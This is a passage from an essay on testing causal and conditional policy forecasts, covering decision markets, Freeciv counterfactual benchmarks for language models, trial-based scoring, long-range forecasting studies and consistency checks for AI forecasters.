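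The logic is sound. If the minister could repeal the tariff alone and immediately, and had told the forecaster everything she knew, her decision couldn't be evidence of a recession that the forecaster had overlooked. But these assumptions suit a grant-maker better than a parliament, where hundreds of people bargain for months and may later change their minds. FutureSearch's own example is a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a legislative pause on training frontier AI models, but one policymaker can't make the pause law. Even when all four assumptions hold, nobody can check the forecast for the option that the decider rejected.

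### Markets that choose the policy

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to make decisions. In a decision market, traders bet on the outcome under each available option, and the decision-maker picks the option whose prices imply the best outcome. The organiser voids all bets on the other options.

Confounding is an obvious objection. Traders who expect parliament to repeal the tariff only in a recession will price a recession into the repeal market, just as forecasters did in the example. Supporters can reply that the problem arises only if the decision reveals something that traders don't know. A decision based only on the market's closing prices reveals nothing beyond those prices.

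This reply works when the decision comes immediately after trading closes. It is weaker when a trader buys on Monday and the decision is due on Friday, because news on Wednesday could change both the decision and the outcome. It also fails if officials act on information that traders don't have. Officials could publish that information before the market closes, or trade on it themselves, but governments have reasons to keep some of it secret.

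Even without the confounding, traders could still profit from lying. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The market forecasts a 60% chance that developer A would finish a project on time and an 80% chance that developer B would. One expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, and this expert can improve only the one for A. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, the organiser voids the forecast for A, and the expert earns nothing. The expert can earn more by correcting A's figure to 70% and pushing B's below that. The manager then hires A, and the organiser pays the expert for the correction and voids the false forecast for B.

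### Why every option needs some chance

Chen and colleagues found a way to make honesty pay. The decision-maker has to draw lots, giving every option some chance, and to divide the payment for each option by its chance of selection. If s is the ordinary score for a forecast about an option and d is the chance of choosing that option, the payment is

s / d.

If an option has probability d of being chosen, and the expert is paid s/d when it is chosen, where s is the ordinary score, the expected payment is d × s/d = s. The expert can no longer gain by influencing the choice, because any change in an option's chance of being chosen is offset by the change in the payment. For an option with a 5% chance, the payment is twenty times the ordinary score.

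Suppose the manager has a 95% chance of hiring the developer who looks better and a 5% chance of hiring the other. The ordinary score is the improvement in the Brier score.

| Expert's forecast for B | Expected payment for A | Expected payment for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 65% (dishonest) | 0.0100 | −0.0225 | −0.0125 |

The expert now loses more from the lie than they gain from the correction to A. The manager would hire B only 5% of the time after the lie, but the penalty is twenty times as large, which makes up for that.

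Chen and colleagues also prove that no scoring method can do this without the lottery. If an option has no chance of being chosen, its outcome can never affect the payment. Two experts who disagree only about that option will therefore expect the same payment from any given report, so no rule can make honesty strictly better than lying for both of them.

The same scaling removes confounding when the chances of repeal are known. Suppose parliament did draw lots, with an 80% chance of repeal in a recession and a 20% chance otherwise. If an organiser divides by these chances, the 240 repeal years with a recession count as 300 and the 140 without one count as 700. Unemployment is then high in 350 of the 1,000 weighted years. The best forecast for repeal falls from 52% to 35%, so the scoring rule now rewards the answer the minister needs. Real parliaments don't publish their chances, so analysts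 would have to guess them.

The lottery can also be expensive. If a sponsor might owe $1,000 on an option before scaling and has a budget of $20,000, that option needs at least a 5% chance of being chosen. The possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that few managers would promise to hire the slower developer occasionally to keep their forecasters honest, and call this "simply not credible behavior". A ministry awarding a thousand small grants might accept a lottery for some of them, but a cabinet seems much less likely to draw lots over a tariff, and less likely still over a war.

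The guarantee has limits even with a lottery. It applies to each forecast on its own, so someone who trades several times could still mislead others early and profit by correcting them later. It also holds only if traders have no stake in the decision itself. An importer who would make millions from repeal might accept losing a few thousand dollars in the market to bring it about.

A decision-maker who consults only one expert can avoid the lottery by giving up most of the forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a later article by the same four researchers, discusses asking a single expert to recommend an action. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, which showed that suitable payments can make such an expert honestly reveal the best option. But the minister then has no tested estimate of how much better that option is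 than the alternatives.

### How AI systems handle conditional questions

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that the models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports this from conversations with researchers at the Institute, who had the impression that the models had somehow misunderstood conditional questions.

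The account omits the scores, model names and number of questions, so it is hard to judge the size of the problem. Conditional questions may also have been harder for everyone, in which case a worse score would not show a misunderstanding. The researchers expected models to improve gradually, thought top superforecasters were still ahead, and would not guess whether the models were better or worse than an average smart person. They were preparing an experiment to measure this. Anyone can already check whether a model's conditional forecasts are consistent with its other forecasts, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

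Alexander suggests that users simply ask the AI system for the causal answer, even though nobody can grade it. People betting on a prediction market would exploit such a vague request, but an AI system has no bet on the answer. The researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten were not enthusiastic about this prompt. A system might well understand the request, but its record on resolved questions would not show whether its causal answers were good.

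### Replaying both branches in a game

In a computer game, researchers can see what would have happened under the other policy. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars over hundreds of turns. The researchers stopped games between computer players at turn 60, gave language models a written report on each civilisation, and asked them to forecast the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later.

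Lee and colleagues tested a policy by copying the saved game, changing one thing and playing on. In one pilot they switched a civilisation's government to a republic, and in the other they added 500 gold to its treasury. The game could continue both with and without the change, so neither branch had to be voided. Confounding wasn't a problem either, because they imposed the change from outside and it was not a sign of anything else happening in the game.

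After being told about the change, all nine models in the pilots made forecasts that were, on average, closer to the outcome of the altered game than their original forecasts, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In a further check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.165, when the "if" clause changed nothing, but it rose to 0.360 with the real switch to a republic.

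Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to the change and not just to the wording. But a score of 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50% every time. The models seem to have revised their forecasts in a useful direction, but Opus 4.5, at least, still forecast the altered game poorly.

The researchers describe these pilots, which tested only two changes, as demonstrations. They have not yet released the ordinary conditional questions for the game, so nobody can use the game to measure how much harder causal forecasts are than conditional ones. There is also no good human standard for comparison, because the ten people in a trial of unconditional questions did only about as well as a forecast that spread its probability evenly.

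Luck also affects the results when each branch has only one recorded outcome. A civilisation might do better as a republic because it happened to win a battle. Lee and colleagues propose replaying the same position many times with different random numbers, then scoring each forecast against how often the event occurred. That would come close to measuring the true effect, which is impossible for a real policy.

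It is unclear how well these results would carry over to real governments. Astral Codex Ten argues that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and in the world, even if the game is easier. The best evidence so far concerns ordinary yes-or-no questions. Across 30 models, rankings in the game correlated moderately (0.43) with rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, whereas a real trading partner might respond to a tariff in a way nobody has tried before.

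A second study of Freeciv points to a different risk in policy forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes-or-no probability. More capable models did better 30 turns ahead (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse 210 turns ahead (−0.42). Their forecasts assumed that rapid growth would continue, so their highest estimates were far too high when it stopped. More capable models still did better on yes-or-no questions about the game, so a benchmark of only such questions would not have revealed the problem.

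The same thing happened with simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. Merrill and colleagues showed the models only the growth phase, as unlabelled numbers, and did not ask what the intervention would achieve. But an official estimating the benefit of a lockdown has to subtract the expected cases with a lockdown from the expected cases without one. If a model extends the growth too far in its forecast without a lockdown, it will overestimate the benefit, even if its forecast with a lockdown is right.

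Researchers were testing people in simulations well before this. IARPA, the agency behind the tournament that produced the superforecasters, planned to start a programme called FOCUS in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*. After an intelligence failure, reviewers often conclude that analysts would have avoided it if they had checked their assumptions or considered more hypotheses. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* points out that little research had measured whether such claims were accurate, although their lessons often become best practice.

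Since nobody can re-run history, IARPA's FOCUS programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA says the programme helped analysts work out how events would have differed if someone had acted differently, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. FOCUS is therefore a useful precedent for the method but weak evidence about how well people make such forecasts.

### Forecasting trial results

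Randomised trials show roughly what happens in the real world both with and without a treatment. Researchers choose at random who gets the treatment, so the two groups should be alike in every other way on average, and the difference between their outcomes estimates the treatment's effect. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system about the common cold, its answer mentioned a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light that had found no significant reduction in infections. Before the results came out, an organiser could have asked forecasters how large the reduction would be.

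A trial measures an effect imprecisely, but that doesn't spoil the scoring. If the trial is unbiased, a forecaster's expected squared error is

(forecast − true effect)² + (standard error)².

Suppose the true reduction is four percentage points and the trial's standard error is three points. The expected squared error is 9 for a forecast of four points and 25 for a forecast of no effect. The trial's imprecision adds 9 to both, so the better forecaster will still have a lower average error over enough trials. Asking about the size of the effect is also more informative than asking whether the result will be statistically significant, because significance depends partly on how many people took part.

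The organiser would need to choose trials from a public register before the results were known. Journals tend to prefer striking findings, so a set of published trials would reward forecasters who always expected large effects. Results can also leak through conference talks and drafts, which an AI system could find more easily than a person could.

Models that forecast elections and prices accurately may not forecast the results of trials as well. Wu and colleagues found that six leading models performed close to chance at telling real scientific findings from altered versions. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't directly measure how well models forecast policy effects, because the findings were not mainly about public policy and the models chose between two statements instead of estimating an effect.

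A correct forecast of a trial's result may not show what the policy would do at full scale. A job-training course might help its 500 participants find work partly by letting them overtake other applicants. If the government then trained everyone, there would be fewer people to overtake, and the benefit could shrink or vanish.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes chance or an arbitrary rule creates a comparison that nobody planned. An oversubscribed school may give out places by lottery, or a benefit may stop at a fixed income, so that families just below the cutoff get the money and almost identical families just above it do not. Researchers can use these natural experiments to study policies that no government would agree to randomise.

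They are also practical for testing AI systems, because the policy can be years old. If nobody has yet compared the families on either side of the line, a model can't have memorised the answer, and forecasters only have to wait for the analysis. The model could still have read about what happened to those families, so the organiser would have to check what was already public.

However, the answer depends on the researchers' assumptions. Two competent teams might disagree about which families are comparable and so reach different estimates from the same data. An organiser can avoid this by specifying the data and method in advance. But forecasters are then partly predicting what that method will produce, and those who think it is flawed have to predict its mistakes.

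Even when some effects of a policy can be measured, many others may not be. Suppose a court exempted half of the products covered by the tariff because of a drafting error. Comparing the exempt products with the rest could show how the tariff affected prices, but it couldn't directly show the effect on national unemployment, because the workers who make both sets of products live in the same economy.

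### Policies that no test reaches

The hardest policies to test are those that a government adopts once, for the whole country. When a country goes to war or joins a currency union, no part of it is left out to serve as a comparison. Measuring the effect would require an otherwise identical country that made the other choice, and none exists. A pause on training frontier AI models has the same problem, and much of its effect would depend on how rival governments responded.

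Officials can test some of the steps in an argument for such a policy. They could ask an AI system whether a court would block the pause, or whether a rival government would announce one within six months. Some of these questions will resolve whatever parliament does, and the answers would show how well the system predicts what courts and rival governments do. But the policy's overall benefit also depends on how the steps fit together and on what would have happened without the pause.

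Slow effects pose a different problem, because forecasts of them can't be scored soon enough to be useful. A trial of a new school curriculum might report test scores after two years, while the minister cares about wages after twenty. By the time those wages are known, the AI system that made the forecast will be long out of date, and the schools will be using a different curriculum.

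## Does accuracy on resolved questions carry over to other judgements about public affairs?

A minister choosing a school curriculum can't wait twenty years to find out whether an AI system forecast wages correctly, so she has to judge the system by its record elsewhere. That record comes mostly from questions that other people wrote about elections, prices and wars, and that resolved within months. To rely on it, she has to make three assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others are true: that the system's accuracy holds over longer periods, that it holds on unfamiliar subjects, and that a system good at assigning probabilities is also good at the other work of advising her.

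### Twenty-five years ahead

There is little evidence about long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy points out that old forecasts are often too vague to score, and that an agency may stop publishing the relevant figures before a forecast comes due. The main exception is a study that began in 1988, when Tetlock asked people who studied world politics how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. He asked again in 1997 and added questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores.

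Thirteen people took part in the study in 1988 and 34 in 1997, spending about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

On nuclear weapons, career specialists had a better average Brier score (0.034) than the others (0.057). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to show which group was better. Both groups mostly beat a forecaster who knew in advance how often such changes would happen and gave every case that probability.

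*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, measured discrimination, or how well forecasters told apart outcomes that did and didn't happen, at different time horizons. For nuclear proliferation, this is roughly the chance that a forecaster had given a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
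|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The subject of a forecast mattered more than its time horizon. Specialists were better at distinguishing what would happen from what would not on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead than anyone was on borders five years ahead. Daniel Treisman, who commented on the study, suggests this is because nuclear programmes have a few well-defined requirements, while borders change for reasons that differ from case to case.

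These results rest on very few events. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea went nuclear, and the first two did so in the same year. The specialists' average 25-year forecasts were between 71% and 75% for those three countries, but also 52% for Iran. The team had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and it attributes the success partly to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The study therefore doesn't conflict with Tetlock's earlier finding that experts did barely better than chance on most events five years away.

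The same people also forecast the use of a nuclear weapon in war. The proliferation specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, compared with 18% from the others, and scored better because none was used. They would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war before 2007. For the next 100 years, the specialists' forecast was 40% and the others' was 42%, so even a reader who fully trusted the specialists' record would learn almost nothing from it about the coming century.

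None of these forecasters was an AI system, and a current model can't take the 1997 test because its training data covers what happened next. Li and colleagues showed that telling a model to ignore such knowledge doesn't work. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then asking it to forecast them. A developer could approximate this by training a model only on old text, but there is much less old text, so the model would probably be weaker than the ones governments use.

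### Forecasting AI progress

Good forecasters have repeatedly done badly at predicting the progress of AI, a subject unfamiliar to them. In mid-2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict how models would do on two tests. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the results were far out in the tail of the predictions. It adds that by the second year machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while forecasters from the company Hypermind still underestimated progress.

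The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in a larger group. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Institute's tournament on threats to humanity between June and October 2022, and that 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. A second summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts each assigned to the AI results that occurred.

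| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people expected too much from climate technology, so a reader can't correct their forecasts by assuming that forecasters always expect too little change. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

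Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Even so, the superforecasters had earned their title on questions about world affairs, and their skill gave them no advantage on these subjects over extending the current trend.

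### One miss or several?

Some researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten deny that AI is a special problem for forecasters. Even well-calibrated forecasters get some questions wrong, and the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. On this view, forecasters made one mistake, expecting slower progress between 2022 and 2026, and it made them wrong on many questions.

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities in the table would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If all four depended on whether AI in general advanced quickly, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. Even at 2.3%, the forecasts were an embarrassing miss, but a competent forecaster could make one like it.

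The other explanation is that good forecasters' usual method fails for AI. They normally start from how often something has happened and adjust a little for present circumstances. People who reasoned from a general theory, such as the theory that models improve regularly with more computing power, may have done better.

The timing favours this second explanation. A single miss should stop causing errors once forecasters have seen it and adjusted, but Hypermind's forecasters were too low again after a year of surprises. Alexander reported partway through the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup that Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win, and a bot won. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that in 2026 AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and Astral Codex Ten counts that forecast as a failure too. But these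 examples come from people looking for misses, and forecasts of AI progress that turned out right or too high get less attention. A fixed list of questions, written each year before anyone knew the results, would settle the matter, because if forecasters had only been unlucky, their later forecasts would miss in both directions.

Users can't easily fix the problem with a prompt. Researchers at the Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when users ask an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress, it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that would imply.

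A good short-run record is also not a guide to whose long-run views to believe. In the Institute's tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This doesn't prove that skill fails to last, because accurate forecasters disagreed with each other about 2100 and some of them may be right. Thirty-eight questions, several of them about the same AI boom, are also a poor measure of skill, which could hide a weak correlation. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030 and will allow a test over eight years.

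### What a probability leaves to somebody else

A minister who accepts a forecast still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose she had used the proliferation specialists' five-year forecasts and sanctioned every country they gave at least a 30% chance of going nuclear. According to Tetlock and colleagues' follow-up, she would have sanctioned 82% of the countries that went nuclear and 4% of those that didn't. With a lower threshold, she would have sanctioned more countries of both kinds.

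The right threshold depends on values. She should act at 10% if missing a new nuclear power is nine times as bad as sanctioning a harmless country, but wait for 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. Two governments could use the same accurate forecasts and reasonably act differently, and their Brier scores would not measure how well either had weighed the harms. Alexander suggests a similar division of work, in which an AI system asked how to vote would describe what each candidate's administration would probably bring, and the user would decide which outcome was better.

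In forecasting contests, someone else decides which questions are worth asking. A system that estimates the probability of a ceasefire by June very well hasn't shown that it would have thought to ask about the harvest instead. Explaining causes is also a separate skill. Tetlock and colleagues' follow-up gives the example of a 30% chance that Iran will go openly nuclear. Officials can't learn from that forecast whether lighter sanctions or an ultimatum would lower the chance.

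Tournaments give almost no credit for knowing when to abstain, and entrants who skip questions usually fall in the rankings. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 1% and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. He supports such a treaty and decided not to lose hope, because he thought the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. He admits that this looks bad, since he was rejecting the first answer that really challenged him. His excuse may still be correct, and a tournament could help to check it by letting entrants decline a question and take the base rate as their forecast. A system that could identify the questions on which the base rate was likely to beat its own forecast would score better by declining them.

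### Do accurate forecasters give better reasons?

The three main contests score forecasters' probabilities but not their explanations, so the results can't show whether accuracy carries over to other judgements. A direct test would have readers grade the explanations before anyone knew the outcomes and then compare the grades with the forecasters' accuracy.

The 25-year study offers an indirect test, because it shows whether forecasters understood how risk accumulates. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance over T periods is

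1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If the risk of nuclear war stays constant at 1% a year, the chance of one within a century is 63%. By the same formula, someone who gives an event a 20% chance over five years should give it 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this formula requires. The proliferation specialists, who were also the most accurate group, came closest to it, and Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that coherent reasoning and accuracy go together. The evidence for this is weak, because in their regression the specialists' departures from the formula did not differ significantly from other people's (p = 0.31). Some forecasters might also have departed from the formula because they had good reason to expect the risk to change over time.

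The best clue for AI systems comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Bridgewater and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers trained a small model to revise a larger model's forecasts on related questions. Its revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% when it could read the larger model's reasoning and by 2.7% when it couldn't. The reasoning evidently held useful information that the probabilities left out. But it included evidence from web searches as well as argument, so the extra improvement may have come from the facts. The experiment also used only one forecasting system, so it can't show whether more accurate systems give better explanations.

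### Checks that need no outcome

Related probabilities must be consistent with each other, and anyone can check today whether they are, even for events decades away. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a government will call an early election, a 50% chance that the opposition will win if it does, and a 30% chance that both will happen. The first two figures imply a 20% chance of both (0.4 × 0.5), so at least one of the three is wrong.

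A trader could exploit the mismatch by betting against the model at its own odds. The trader sells the model a bet that pays $1 if both events happen, for 30 cents. The trader then spends 20 cents on a combination of bets on the other two forecasts that gives the same payout in the same circumstances, and makes 10 cents whatever happens.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used a guaranteed profit of this kind to measure inconsistency. They ran ten types of check on versions of eight language models and correlated the results with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency rose exactly in line with forecasting error.

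| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| The election example (conditional) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general knowledge test, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check tracked accuracy well on both sets, but the ten checks together tracked it only slightly better than an ordinary knowledge test. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation exists because better models do better at everything. They also tested few models, all from 2024, and the conditional check looks especially good partly because readers can pick it out after seeing all ten results.

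Passing a consistency check doesn't make a forecast accurate. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, which would require 25% for both events happening. Even a forecaster who passes every check can be wrong. If the model in the example gave 4% to an early election that was nearly certain, 50% to an opposition win and 2% to both, its answers would be fully consistent.

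Making forecasts more consistent may not make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's answers until they agreed better with one another. The adjusted answers did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The smallest correction is to change both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it worse. The average squared distance from the true chances still falls in the second case, from 0.020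 to 0.0125, because the other forecast improves by more. For simple constraints like this one, the smallest correction can never increase that average, but it may help very little and can worsen the one forecast the user wanted.

Their own results show even more clearly that forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. They asked an untrained language model to reconcile forecasts on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. It removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. The trained model left some inconsistencies and produced the 9.3% improvement. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so much of the new method's benefit may come from using several forecasts instead of one.

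Consistency checks are most attractive for distant questions, and Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 checks about events up to 2028. But they measured how consistency relates to accuracy on questions that resolved within about four months, so using the checks for 2028 assumes that the relationship holds over longer periods. For now, passing a check is only weak evidence for a long-range forecast, though failing one is good evidence against it.

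Agreement between forecasters is even weaker evidence. When Alexander asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three may have relied on similar evidence about past failures, so they could easily make the same mistake.

### Is there room above the best humans?

Alexander quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They think much of what happens is random and good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could foresee.

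In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives a chance of about 70% that AI systems will go far beyond the best humans. He is replying to Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sport and 6% on film takings. Alexander argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues work hard to keep matches even. In that study, the markets' Brier score on sport was 0.04 better than forecasting 50% every time, while the Pros' score on Metaculus is 0.13 better. This difference is a good reason not to apply the sports result to geopolitics, but it only shows how much uncertainty people have already removed, not how much is left.

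His estimates use a rough scale based on Metaculus scores, and he guessed some of the values.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Best general AI model | 20 |
| Best AI forecasting system | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Two estimates of where AI might stop | 56 and 65 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

The figure of 56 assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models. The figure of 65 assumes that it will beat Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, by as much as that team says it beats ordinary superforecasters. Both calculations assume a further advance and describe what it would look like, so they can't show that it will happen.

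If AI systems stayed between 35 and 50 for several years while the underlying models kept improving, Narayanan and Kapoor would look right. Scores above 56 would favour Alexander. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two, but that may be too soon. If the best system gains 0.9 points a month, as he estimates, it would reach about 41 after a year, which the best human teams may already match, and about 52 after two.

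Researchers could average human and AI forecasts to test sooner whether people working without AI have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. If the two sets of forecasts were equally accurate but typically 20 percentage points apart, their average would have a Brier score 0.01 better than either. A reliable gain of that size would show that people without AI had not reached the limit.

Even so, the room for improvement could be small. The Pros' lead of 0.13 over a constant 50% implies a Brier score of about 0.12. Even a forecaster who knew the exact chance of every event would not score zero. If the Pros' probabilities are typically ten percentage points from the true ones, that forecaster would score 0.11, only 0.01 better than the Pros. If they are typically 20 points off, that forecaster would score 0.08.

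A system could therefore become better than any human while giving the actual outcome only about 3% more probability than the Pros do. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, Metaculus would need about 290 shared questions, or roughly a year of tournaments, to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead.
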